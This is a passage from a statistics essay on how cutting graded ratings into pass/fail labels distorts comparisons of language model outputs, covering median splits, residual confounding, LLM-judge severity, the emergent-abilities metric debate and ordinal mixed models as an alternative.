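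A five-point scale has only four possible cut-offs, which limits how much choosing among them can inflate the false positive rate. If two models are equally good and the five grades are equally common, picking the cut-off that gives the most significant difference produces a false positive about 15% of the time in a large sample, three times the nominal 5%. An automatic judge that scores from 0 to 100 offers far more cut-offs, and the false positive rate approaches the one in the medical studies. Fixing the cut-off before looking at the results avoids this problem.

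### Median cut-offs and fixed cut-offs

A median split avoids tuning the cut-off to the outcome, but the median depends on the sample. Royston and colleagues cite a review that found 19 different cut-offs for S-phase fraction in breast cancer research. Ten studies had used their own median, and their cut-offs ranged from 2.6% to 12.5%. A tumor at 8% would be "high" in some of these studies and "low" in others. Published cut-offs in general vary even more. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* describes a review of one bladder cancer marker in which the cut-off for a positive result ranged from 1% to 75% staining.

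The same would happen with model outputs. If a developer splits each model's scores at that model's own median, about half of every model's outputs are "good", even if one model is much better than another. "Good" then means "better than usual for this model", so the labels can't be compared across datasets.

On a scale with few grades, many ratings can equal the median, so the result of a median split can also depend on which group those ratings go in. In the two-model example, the median of all 200 ratings is 4, and 65 of the ratings are exactly 4. B wins by 65 to 60 if the analyst puts the 4s in the upper group, but A wins by 40 to 20 if they go in the lower group. Readers can't tell which rule was used if the report mentions only a "median split".

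A fixed cut-off, such as "4 or higher", keeps the same wording across datasets. But when most scores are bunched at one end, it leaves very few cases on one side, and the comparison loses most of its statistical power. When Royston and colleagues split patients at age 65, only 14.5% were in the older group. A fixed cut-off also keeps its meaning only if raters use the scale in the same way, and automatic raters often don't.

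### Toxicity scores and AI judges

Toxicity classifiers give a text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Texts that score 0.49 and 0.51 then get opposite labels.

The human rating that matches a classifier score of 0.5 depends on the classifier. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had 15 people rate the toxicity of each of 521 sentences from 1 to 7, and converted the scores of two popular classifiers to the same scale. On average, Google's Perspective scored the sentences 0.82 points lower than people did, and Detoxify 1.03 points lower, which is 0.14 and 0.17 on the classifiers' original scale of 0 to 1. If the gap were the same for every sentence, a cut-off of 0.5 on Perspective would catch only sentences with a human rating equivalent to about 0.64 or higher on that scale.

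That translation is rough because an average gives little information about the sentences near the cut-off. In addition, Perspective's score is the probability that a text is toxic, so a mildly rude sentence can score high if it is almost certainly rude. Some of the gap may come from comparing this probability with a judgment of severity.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges and often convert their scores to pass or fail. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten models with three prompts and four rating scales. Most combinations gave averages close to the human average, typically differing by 0.11 points on the 7-point scale. But changing only the scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. A pass mark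 at the midpoint would therefore be stricter on one scale than on another, even with the same judge and the same sentences.

Judges can also be consistently generous or harsh. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate pairs of answers in which the preferred one was already known. The preferred answers often got more than 8 out of 10, but the rejected ones scored only slightly lower, so a pass mark in the middle of the scale would pass nearly everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and a smaller model did so in 16.9%, largely because of ties. Scores also changed when the same judge rated the same answer again, so answers near the pass mark could pass on one run and fail on the next.

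*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the opposite tendency on a set of student essays. One judge scored below the human label in 86.1% of cases and above it in 0.5%. Several others also made nearly all their errors in that direction.

A consistent error of this kind may not change how individual essays rank, but it has the same effect as moving the pass mark. Suppose a judge in the two-model example grades every answer one point lower than people do, except those already at the lowest grade. With a pass mark of 4, only the answers that people gave a 5 will pass. Model A then wins by 40 to 20, although people using the same pass mark would have preferred B.

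When a judge is asked only for a verdict, the judge applies a cut-off that we can't see. In their second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave judges 600 difficult questions with a model's answers and the correct answers, and asked only whether each answer was right. The judges were accurate 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is high partly because the "true" verdict on 429 of the items was defined as the one every judge gave, so all the judges were automatically correct on those items.

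The errors are more informative. The researchers measured leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a wrong answer. More detailed prompts reduced that share by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models could change it by up to 56.1 points. If two judges each err on 3.5% of items, a 56.1-point difference in leniency changes the measured pass rate by about 4 points, which is most of the 5-point gap between 65 and 60 in the two-model example.

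### Sudden jumps in ability

Cut-offs also figure in a dispute about how language models improve. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which appear abruptly once models reach a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the abruptness often comes from the metric the researcher chose.

Many tests give credit only for an entirely correct answer. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score on whole answers rises from 0.6% to 11%, and the model still looks barely able to add. A similar rise in p, from 0.8 to 0.99, raises the score from 11% to 90%. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues counted correct digits instead, performance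 on addition improved gradually as models grew.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version. Suppose a model's score z rises smoothly with its size s, as z = a · log s + b, and the model's result is scored as a success only when z exceeds a cut-off τ. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, even though z is still rising smoothly.

Whole-answer scoring suits someone who needs the sum, because they need every digit to be right. For that person, the model really does become useful quite quickly. But the score is a poor basis for predicting when that will happen, because a model that gets eight digits right receives the same failing score as one that gets none right.

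Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) used two large multiple-choice exams, where each answer is scored as right or wrong. They also measured the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the error in its predicted probabilities. All three measures stayed flat until the model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, and then improved. So right-or-wrong scoring didn't cause the threshold on those exams.

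*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists further tasks with jumps on continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent abilities across a large collection of tests. Their measure compares the total improvement with the typical step between models, and an ability counts as emergent only if the result is above a cut-off. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, which is below the cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

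*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition many times with different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the models could handle longer sums. Scoring whole answers as right or wrong would have sorted the models into two groups whether or not the clusters were real, so the researchers replaced that score with the model's largest error on any single token, which changes continuously. The two clusters remained, which showed that the scoring had not created them.

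## Can cutting create effects that are not there?

When several predictors are correlated with each other, a cut can make a predictor that has no effect appear significant. Researchers sometimes defend cutting by arguing that it lowers power, so an effect that is still significant afterwards must be solid. That argument is reasonable when an analyst relates one predictor to one outcome and fixes the cut-off in advance.

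MacCallum and colleagues give an example with 100 simulated observations of an outcome, Y, and two predictors, X₁ and X₂. The correlation is 0.70 between X₁ and Y, 0.35 between X₂ and Y, and 0.50 between the two predictors. They first ran a multiple regression, which estimates what each predictor contributes while holding the other constant. The coefficient was 0.70 for X₁ and 0.00 for X₂. X₂ correlates with Y only because it correlates with X₁ (0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35).

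They then split both predictors at their medians and compared the average outcome across the four resulting groups. X₂ now had a significant effect (F = 5.26, p = 0.02), but the analysis explained only 40% of the variance in Y, compared with 50% before the split.

Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney showed in 1993 that these false effects come from bias in the estimates, not from an unlucky sample, so collecting more data doesn't remove them.

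The two of them later worked through the possible combinations of cut and uncut variables with two other statisticians. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, give formulas for the partial correlation between X₂ and Y, which is the correlation that remains after removing what X₁ can predict of each. With the correlations from the example, it should be zero. Cutting both predictors raises it to 0.12, which would make X₂ significant in about 22% of random samples of 100, instead of the nominal 5%. (MacCallum and colleagues' sample had a partial correlation of about 0.23, so it shows the problem more dramatically than most would.)

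Cutting only X₁ is worse, with a partial correlation of 0.17, while cutting only X₂ creates no false effect. The false effect depends on whether the analyst has cut X₁, the variable that matters. If X₁ keeps its full scale, the regression can fully account for its relationship with X₂. If X₁ becomes a label, the regression accounts only for the part that the label records, and an uncut X₂ is still correlated with the rest. Cutting Y as well weakens the false effect, to 0.10 when X₂ is uncut, but doesn't eliminate it.

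### Where the false effect comes from

Suppose Y equals βX₁ plus noise, and X₂ has a correlation of ρ with X₁ but no effect on Y. All three variables are jointly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst cuts X₁ at its median, then estimates the effect of X₂ while controlling for the resulting label.

Controlling for the label means comparing observations within the same half. X₁ averages 0.798 in the upper half and −0.798 in the lower half. As with any median cut of a normal variable, the label accounts for 0.637 of the variance in X₁, and the rest lies within the halves.

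X₂ also averages 0.798ρ in one half and −0.798ρ in the other, so its variance within the halves is 1 − 0.637ρ². By the same reasoning, the covariance between X₁ and X₂ within the halves is ρ − 0.637ρ, or ρ(1 − 0.637).

Dividing that covariance by the variance of X₂ gives the rise in X₁ that goes with a one-unit rise in X₂ among observations with the same label. Each unit of X₁ adds β to Y, and the regression credits this to X₂:

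false slope = βρ(1 − 0.637) / (1 − 0.637ρ²).

With β = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, the false slope is about 0.15. Without controlling for X₁, it would be βρ, or 0.35, so controlling for the label removes a little over half of it.

This false effect would be statistically significant on an ordinary test in about 39% of samples of 100, two thirds of samples of 200 and 97% of samples of 500. More data make the estimate more precise, but it approaches 0.15 instead of zero.

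The formula also covers other ways of recording X₁. The analyst only has to replace 0.637 with the share of X₁'s variance that the recorded version captures:

| How the analyst records X₁ | Share of variance captured | False slope for X₂ | Significant in samples of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0.35 | nearly always |
| Two labels, 84% of cases in the upper one | 0.44 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Two labels, cut at the median | 0.64 | 0.15 | 66% |
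| Five grades of equal size | 0.90 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Full scale | 1 | 0 | 5% |

Five grades still leave a false slope, but it is less than a third the size of the one a median cut leaves. A lopsided cut leaves a larger false slope than a median cut, for the same reason that it loses more power.

Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. A confounder is a variable that is related to both the suspected cause and the outcome without being affected by either, such as age in a study of diet and heart disease. In 2004 Peter Austin and Lawrence Brunner showed that cutting a normally distributed confounder into categories can lead to false findings in logistic regression. In *Effects of categorization method, regression type, and variable distribution on the inflation of Type-I error rate*, Barnwell-Ménard, Li and Cohen tested how far that result extends by running 9,600 simulations in which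 the suspected cause had no effect. They varied the shape of the confounder's distribution, the strength of the relationships, the sample size and the number of categories, and used both linear and logistic regression.

The false positive rate was above 10% in most scenarios and often reached 100%. It rose with larger samples and stronger relationships, and fell when the confounder had more categories. The one exception was a confounder that truly had two states but that researchers could observe only through a continuous measurement, such as diabetes observed through blood glucose. In that case, the measurement and the label are both imperfect indicators of the true state, so cutting the measurement doesn't necessarily make the control for the confounder worse.

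### A hypothetical example with correctness and length

Suppose a developer wants to know whether annotators favor long answers. In this invented dataset, annotators care only about correctness, and overall preference rises by 0.7 for each one-unit increase in correctness. Longer answers tend to be more correct (a correlation of 0.5), perhaps because they include the working.

The developer knows that longer answers tend to be more correct, so they sensibly control for correctness when testing whether length affects preference. But the dataset's correctness grades have already been split at the median into "good" and "bad". In the regression, preference rises by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length, which is almost certain to be statistically significant with 500 answers. The developer concludes that annotators reward padding, and may start penalizing long answers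 in training.

Among the answers labeled "good", the longer ones were more correct on average. Annotators preferred them for that reason, and none favored length itself. The label does not record the difference in correctness.

The false slope adds to any real effect of length. If annotators slightly disliked length, with a true slope of −0.15, the two slopes would cancel out and the developer would find no effect. If longer answers were less correct on average, the false slope would be negative and annotators would seem to punish length. A cut can therefore hide a bias as well as exaggerate one, so finding no effect after a cut doesn't mean there is no bias.

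Suppose the developer also sorts answers into "short" and "long" at the median length. The average correctness of each group, in standard deviations from the overall mean, is then:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Bad | −0.90 | −0.60 |

In both rows the long answers are more correct by 0.30. With a slope of 0.7, length appears to add 0.21 to preference.

Sampling the same number of answers from each of the four groups wouldn't fix this. The two labels would no longer be correlated, but the averages within the groups would stay the same. MacCallum and colleagues describe how Lloyd Humphreys and Dachler criticized a study with this kind of design in 1969. The study, which looked at intelligence, social class and rote learning, treated related characteristics as if they were independent.

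### False interactions

Cutting graded judgments into good and bad labels can also create false interactions, in which the effect of one variable appears to depend on the level of another. For example, length might appear to help correct answers more than incorrect ones when it does not.

In the table above, the gap between short and long answers is the same in both rows, so there is no interaction. MacCallum and colleagues found the same in their example. However, this result depends on cutting at the median. Suppose the developer uses lenient cut-offs, so that 84% of answers are "good" and 84% are "long". Long answers are now more correct than short ones by 0.54 among the good answers, but by only 0.18 among the bad ones. Length seems to matter three times as much in a good answer, although annotators still ignore it. Thoresen (2019), in *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization*,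 derives exact expressions for when this happens in a linear model with two normally distributed predictors. Simulations in the same paper show that the problem also occurs with other distributions.

Maxwell and Delaney identified curvature as another source of false interactions. If X₁ has a curved effect on Y, cutting both predictors, even at the median, can make the curve look like an interaction. For example, suppose correctness matters a lot among poor answers but less among very good ones, so that preference equals 0.7X₁ − 0.2X₁² plus noise. With both cuts at the median and a correlation of 0.5 between correctness and length, length appears to add 0.33 to preference among the bad answers but only 0.09 among the good ones.

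That pattern appears because the longer bad answers are less bad, on the part of the scale where correctness counts most. A developer could easily misattribute it, for example to annotators giving credit for effort when an answer is wrong.

Some researchers cut only one of three variables in half, then compare how strongly the other two are related in each half. MacCallum and colleagues cite a 1990 simulation by Bissonnette and others, which found that this method often detects interactions that don't exist. A regression that kept both predictors on their full scales and included their product had the correct false positive rate and detected real interactions more often.

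### Why keeping the grades is not a complete cure

Errors in the grades themselves cause the same kind of confounding. *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression when independent variables are measured with error* (Brunner and Austin, 2009) reports unacceptably high false positive rates when the variables in a regression contain measurement error. The formula for the false slope shows why. If 80% of the variance in correctness ratings reflects true correctness and the rest is random error, the share captured is 0.80 even without rounding, and the false slope in the length example is 0.09.

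Cutting the same noisy ratings at the median makes this worse. The share captured falls to 0.80 × 0.637, or 0.51, and the false slope rises to 0.20. Averaging several annotators' ratings before the analysis would reduce the random error, but this helps only if the average isn't then cut in two.

Ceilings can also create false effects. Austin and Brunner simulated controlling for a variable whose scale was too short at the top, so that everyone above a certain level got the same score. The false positive rate, which should have been 5%, approached 100% in large samples. A correctness scale has this weakness if most answers receive the top grade, because it can't separate an adequate answer from an excellent one. After looking at statistical corrections, Austin and Brunner concluded that designing scales without a ceiling is better.

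Domingue et al. (2022) show that linear models can produce false interactions when the outcome scale is censored, meaning that it stops recording differences beyond some point, or when its steps represent unequal distances. A preference scale from −3 to 3 could have both problems.

Treating grades as ordinary numbers can also cause errors when the grades are a control variable. Vargha and colleagues construct a small dataset in which X and Y are unrelated at each of three levels of a third variable, Z. Their partial correlation is still −0.13 when Z is controlled for as a number. X is usually high and Y usually low at the middle level of Z, and the reverse is true at the lowest level. A straight line can't fit that pattern. Entering each level of Z as its own category correctly gives a partial correlation of zero. For a five-grade rating, this adds only a few coefficients.

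### The dispute over median splits

In 2015 the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published a defense of the median split, two critical replies and a response. In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) accept that cuts can produce false effects but argue that critics have overstated the risk. They point out that Maxwell and Delaney's best-known illustration has only 16 observations and a correlation of 0.996 between one predictor and the outcome, which hardly resembles real behavioral data.

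The researchers ran simulations with 375 combinations of correlations and sample sizes, drawing 10,000 samples for each. When the predictors were uncorrelated, cutting X₁ left the estimated slope for X₂ unchanged. When the correlation between them was 0.5, the average slope for X₂ rose from 0.199 to 0.242. The researchers consider this increase of 0.043 negligible, because a typical behavioral study is far too small to detect an effect of that size.

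The increase matches the formula for the false slope. It is small because it is an average over many cases in which X₁ had little or no effect on Y, with a mean slope of only about 0.2. If the controlled variable mattered as much as correctness does in the length example, the increase would be 0.15.

The argument about sample size is also weaker for model outputs. *Whose Gold?* has more than 10,000 comparisons, and with that many independent observations, even a false slope of 0.043 would almost always be statistically significant.

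Cutting two correlated predictors raises the risk of a false effect compared with cutting neither, although Iacobucci and colleagues also suggest that it may reduce the risk because it lowers the correlation between them. For median splits, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.33. The variables themselves are still as closely related as before, but the regression now corrects for less of their overlap, and this creates the false effect. Vargha and colleagues' figures show that cutting both does less damage than cutting only the variable that matters.

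Their second simulation is better evidence. They combined a median split on one variable with a treatment randomly assigned to simulated participants. The split didn't create a false treatment effect or a false interaction. This is expected, because random assignment makes ρ zero on average, which makes the false slope zero on average too. Their fairly cautious advice is to use median splits for comparing groups when the other factors are uncorrelated, and to keep the continuous variable when they aren't.

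Gary McClelland and four colleagues disputed these arguments in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) and reported technical errors in the simulations. Rucker et al. recommended regression on the full scale even when the predictors are uncorrelated, since a cut still has drawbacks and brings no statistical benefit. In *The median split* (2015), the defenders responded that neither reply threatened their findings and repeated that median splits are "perfectly acceptable" when independent variables are uncorrelated.

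Both sides therefore agree that cutting correlated predictors is a mistake. They still disagree about whether simpler presentation justifies the loss of power when the predictors are uncorrelated. The critics have the better argument here too. In a letter published in Gelman's post *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, McClelland shows that an analyst can fit the regression to the full data and still report the difference between an average case in the top half and one in the bottom half. This gives readers the same simple comparison with a smaller margin of error.

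In *Beyond the median split*, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed dividing a predictor into three groups and comparing the top with the bottom, which loses less information than a median split. McClelland replied that this is also unsafe with two correlated predictors. If an analyst cuts both into thirds and keeps only the cases at the extremes of both, a correlation of 0.5 between the predictors rises to 0.7. In one of his simulations, a predictor with no effect received a coefficient of 0.11, while the predictor with a real effect received 0.96. Keeping only clear-cut cases therefore doesn't prevent false effects.

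### Which conditions hold for ratings of model outputs?

Attribute ratings rarely meet the condition that makes a median split safe, which is that the predictors are uncorrelated. Annotators grade several properties of the same answer, and many of those properties are related. An answer that explains more tends to be longer and more complex, and a factual error usually makes an answer less helpful as well as less correct. A rater's general impression may also influence every grade. Iacobucci and colleagues expect personality and knowledge scales to have correlations of at least 0.30, even though those scales don't usually describe a single piece of text.

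One recommendation is to test whether the predictors are significantly correlated, and to go ahead with the split if they aren't. This is a weak safeguard in a small sample. With 100 observations, a correlation of 0.18 would not be significant, so the split would go ahead. If the controlled variable has a slope of 0.7, the false slope would still be about 0.05. That would rarely be significant in a sample that size, but it could matter if someone pooled many such studies.

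Some features of an evaluation are unrelated to correctness because researchers assign them at random. Suppose a developer randomizes which of two answers appears first and wants to know whether annotators favor the first one. Controlling for a good/bad correctness label instead of the full grade won't create a false preference for the first position. It will only make the estimate less precise.

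The exception that Barnwell-Ménard and colleagues found may also apply to some attributes. The final answer to an arithmetic problem is either right or wrong, and if annotators care only about that, a two-way label can be an adequate control. This is harder to argue for the correctness of a long explanation, which may contain one small slip or several serious errors, and harder still for helpfulness.

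A developer who still has the grades can check for this by running the regression twice, once with the good/bad label and once with each grade as a separate category. In the length example, using five equal-sized grades would reduce the slope for length from 0.15 to about 0.05. A drop that large suggests that much of the apparent preference for length was a preference for correctness.

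## How can graded ratings be analysed without cutting them?

Three common ways to compare two models' ratings without a cut-off are to average the grades as if they were ordinary numbers, use a rank test, or fit an ordered logit. In the earlier two-model example, the average puts B ahead, while the other two methods put A very slightly ahead. None of these differences is close to statistically significant, unlike the differences at two of the cut-offs.

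### Treating grades as numbers

An average combines the results from every cut-off. On a scale from 1 to 5, it equals 1 plus the shares of ratings at 2 or above, at 3 or above, at 4 or above and at 5. B leads by 15 percentage points at each of the first two cut-offs and by 5 at the third, but trails by 20 at the last. These differences add up to 15 points, so B's average is 0.15 of a grade higher.

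Averaging gives the four cut-offs equal weight, which means assuming that every step up the scale is worth the same. If the step from 4 to 5 were worth more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others, A would have the higher average.

*BeliefScope* (2026), a study of how language models revise their answers, tested whether its result depended on spacing the grades equally by replacing the scores with 5,000 other sets of numbers that kept the grades in order. The estimated effect stayed positive every time. A comparison of two models needs no simulation if one has a larger share of ratings at or above every cut-off, because its average will be higher under any increasing set of numbers.

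One group's ratings stochastically dominate another's if, at every point on the scale, the first group has at least as large a share of ratings at or above that point. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend testing for this before comparing averages or ranks. In their hypothetical survey, college students seem to be sad more often than Marines whether averages or ranks are compared, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students, so neither group dominates.

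Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) describe three problems with averaging ratings: the steps between grades can be uneven, ratings can pile up at the ends of the scale, and groups can have latent values with different spreads. Together, the last two can make average grades differ even when average latent quality is the same. Suppose two models have normally distributed latent quality with a mean of 1, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other a standard deviation of 2. On a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, their average grades are 3.93 and 3.67. The more variable model's average is lower because its best answers can't score above 5, so they don't make up for its worst ones. With 300 ratings per model, a t-test would find a significant difference about three times in four.

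In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) show that averaging grades can suggest a difference in latent quality where none exists (a false alarm), miss a real difference, or reverse it. In three psychology journals, every article they found that analyzed ordinal data had treated the grades as numbers.

*Ordinal Models*, an online tutorial, compares real star ratings of two films and gets opposite results from two methods. A t-test puts one film 0.14 standard deviations ahead, while an ordinal model puts it 0.20 behind, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The tutorial's author admits to cherry-picking the pair. *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) describes another such reversal among 30 films, which persisted when the two models being compared differed only in how they treated the ratings.

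The ordinal models in both examples let each film have its own spread of latent quality. A plain ordered logit assumes one spread for all items, so it wouldn't fully remove the false alarm above. The models in the examples also rely on an assumed normal curve, because ratings don't record how far above the top threshold something lies. If a developer cares about the grades that users actually give, the difference in averages is real, because the erratic model does receive lower grades.

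### Rank tests

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, compares every rating of one model with every rating of the other. In the two-model example, A has the higher rating in slightly more of these pairs than B does, with a p-value of about 0.70.

Selman and colleagues explain that this test is equivalent to an ordered logit whose only predictor is a rating's group. In that model, A's odds of a higher grade are about 1.1 times B's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8.

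For a simple comparison like this, the choice of test often matters little. Long and colleagues simulated two groups with independent ratings on a five-grade scale and found that the t-test, the rank test and the ordered logit had nearly identical power, even in very small samples. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), a study of how deaf and hard of hearing people rate captions, used numerical models for its 7-point ratings and repeated the main analyses with ordinal models. It justified the numerical models on the grounds that the ratings had little skew and didn't pile up at the ends of the scale, which is when the two approaches tend to agree.

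A rank test has a more serious limitation for evaluating language models, which is that it can't adjust for anything else.

### Terms for prompts and annotators

Ratings of model outputs are rarely independent. One annotator may grade hundreds of answers, and several annotators may grade the same answer. An analysis that ignores this counts repeated ratings as new evidence.

*Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzed the POPQUORN dataset to see how annotators' characteristics relate to their ratings. A model with a term for each item but none for each annotator estimated that non-binary annotators gave ratings 0.23 points lower (p = 0.0001). Adding a term for each annotator left the estimate almost unchanged but more than tripled its standard error, and the p-value rose to 0.29. Treating the grades as numbers mattered far less than leaving out the annotators, since numerical and ordinal models gave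 estimates that correlated above 0.91 in the same study's checks on these data.

An ordinal mixed model is an ordered logit with such terms added. For an answer from either of two models, it can take the form

P(grade ≤ k) = σ(τₖ − βm − u − v).

As before, the τₖ are thresholds. The variable m is 1 for the new model and 0 for the old one, so β is the new model's advantage in latent quality. Each prompt has its own u, which is high if both models answer it well, and each annotator has their own v, which is high if they rate generously.

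The analyst assumes that the u's and v's come from normal distributions centered on zero, and the fitting procedure estimates how widely they vary. This pulls the estimate for an annotator with few ratings toward the average, so a few low ratings aren't enough to mark someone as a harsh grader. The analyst can also let β differ between prompts and between annotators, since some people may systematically prefer one model's style.

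*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) used a model of this kind to compare language models' answers with therapists'. The outcome was the difference between the two ratings, from −4 to 4, and the model included a separate term for each participant. Many evaluations still use the version that treats grades as numbers. For example, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) fitted linear mixed models to clinicians' grades of answers about diabetes, with terms for each case and rater. These terms account for repeated ratings, but the models still assume equal steps between adjacent grades.

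Software is part of the reason. *CAFE* (2026), an evaluation framework that picks the statistical model to suit the rating scale, is written mostly in Python but calls R for ordinal models because Python has no standard tool for fitting them.

### How much power does the ordinal model add?

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tested the two kinds of mixed model on simulated evaluations of generated text. They first fitted ordinal models to real ratings of summaries, chatbot replies, restaurant descriptions and other texts to find realistic thresholds and amounts of variation between people and items. They then simulated studies comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 items per system and 3 or 10 ratings per text, and ran 100 simulations for each combination of settings. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter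 of the distance between neighbouring thresholds to the full distance.

The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every setting. With 50 items, it did about as well as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the difference between systems was small or when people and items varied a lot, and nearly disappeared when people and items varied very little.

Those settings are common in practice. In the real data, 9 of 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than about three quarters of the distance between thresholds. A study with 100 items and three ratings per text would need the ordinal model to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, unless the variation was low.

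This is a much larger advantage than Long and colleagues found. Variation between annotators probably explains some of the difference, since Long and colleagues simulated independent ratings. But Howcroft and Rieser also generated their data from an ordinal model, which favors that model. They applied a small-sample correction to the linear model's p-values but not to the ordinal model's, and their smallest studies had only about 12 simulated participants, few enough for a correction to matter. They report power but not false positive rates, so some of the advantage could come from a more lenient test. The doubling of efficiency is best treated as an upper estimate.

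### Thresholds for each annotator

A single term for each annotator moves all of that person's thresholds by the same amount, so it can describe someone who is strict throughout but not someone who avoids the ends of the scale. The analyst can describe both by replacing τₖ with a separate set of thresholds for each annotator.

Estimating separate thresholds takes a lot of data. *Ordinal Models* fits them for six events at which festivalgoers rated their mood from 1 to 6. Only 5 of the 1,160 ratings were 1s. The interval for the boundary between 1 and 2 ran from −2.95 to −2.34 when the events shared thresholds, but from −15.4 to −1.7 for the first event when each had its own. Similarly, annotators who have never given the lowest grade reveal almost nothing about where their lowest threshold is. A compromise is to assume that each person's thresholds vary around a shared set, so that the group's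 data help estimate thresholds for which a person has few ratings.

Judges' overall severity is easier to estimate, and it can vary widely. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 11 language models scored student essays, and the gap between the harshest and the most lenient was 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with human scores were similar, from 0.47 to 0.56, so correlation wouldn't have revealed the difference in severity.

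In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose estimating each grader's severity as part of the evaluation. Their ordered logit includes one term for the model that wrote an answer and another for the grader, so a developer can compare models and check the automatic judge in a single analysis. Adding an interaction between the two terms tests whether judges favor their own answers. Their demonstrations use simulated data.

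Several recent evaluations use a related family, many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing. These models compare neighbouring grades. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), the log-odds of a summary getting grade c + 1 instead of c are

quality − rater severity − dimension severity − τ_c,

where "dimension" is the property that the rater is grading. The thresholds in an ordered logit have to be in order, but these don't. If they come out of order, at least one grade is never the most likely rating at any level of quality.

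*Rating the Raters* (2026) found such disorder on several of its scales when language models did the rating, even though the models mostly agreed with each other. It suggests that merging one or two neighbouring grades would probably fix the milder cases. Disorder is a good reason to merge grades, but merging for this reason requires checking the scale first and usually leaves more than two labels.

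### Reading the odds ratio and recovering a percentage

The exponential of β is called the common odds ratio. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), people rated from 1 to 5 how well labels fitted concepts. A language-model pipeline had written some of the labels, and people had written the others. The common odds ratio was 2.38, with a 95% interval from 1.23 to 4.01. For a given rater and concept, the odds of getting at least a 4 were therefore an estimated 2.38 times as high for a pipeline label as for a human one, and the same ratio applies to at least a 3 or at least a 2.

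Few readers think in odds ratios, so the researchers also report that 79% of the ratings of pipeline labels were 4 or 5, against 63% for human labels. An analyst can work out such percentages from a fitted model for any cut-off. For an average prompt and annotator, the share of ratings above threshold τₖ is

σ(βm − τₖ).

Suppose the threshold between 2 and 3 is −0.5 and the common odds ratio is 2, so β is 0.69. The share of ratings at 3 or higher is then σ(0.5), or 62%, for the old model and σ(1.19), or 77%, for the new one.

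To get the share over all prompts and annotators, the analyst averages this formula over the estimated spread of u and v. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the shares become about 60% and 71%. The odds ratio between them is only 1.7, because averaging over easy and hard prompts and over strict and generous annotators shrinks the difference. Analysts should expect a similar gap when they compare a mixed model's odds ratio with one calculated from raw percentages.

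A developer can therefore use every grade in the analysis and still report "71% rated 3 or higher". The accuracy of that percentage depends on whether the same β applies at every threshold, as the model assumes.

### When one odds ratio doesn't fit

Statisticians call this the proportional-odds assumption. It clearly fails for the two-model example:

| Ratings that count as good | Model A | Model B | Odds ratio, A against B |
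|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 80 | 95 | 0.21 |
| 3 or higher | 70 | 85 | 0.41 |
| 4 or higher | 60 | 65 | 0.81 |
| Only 5 | 40 | 20 | 2.67 |

The common odds ratio of about 1.1 is a kind of average of these four, and describes none of them well.

Uddin, Bashir and Kahan (2023), in *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes in COVID-19*, give a hypothetical trial in which a treatment cuts deaths from 10% to 2.5% but has a modest effect on other outcomes. The odds ratio for survival is 4.33, while the common odds ratio is 1.50. Detecting the effect takes 767 patients with the ordinal model and 326 with a cut between death and survival. The ordinal model would have the same problem with a new language model that mainly eliminates disastrous answers.

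They also checked 38 analyses from 16 real trials. In 55% of them, the common odds ratio differed from the odds ratio for survival by more than 25%. Many of those differences could be due to chance, since deaths were fairly rare and most of the trials were small. But on average the common odds ratio was 16.8% lower, which chance is less likely to explain (p = 0.02).

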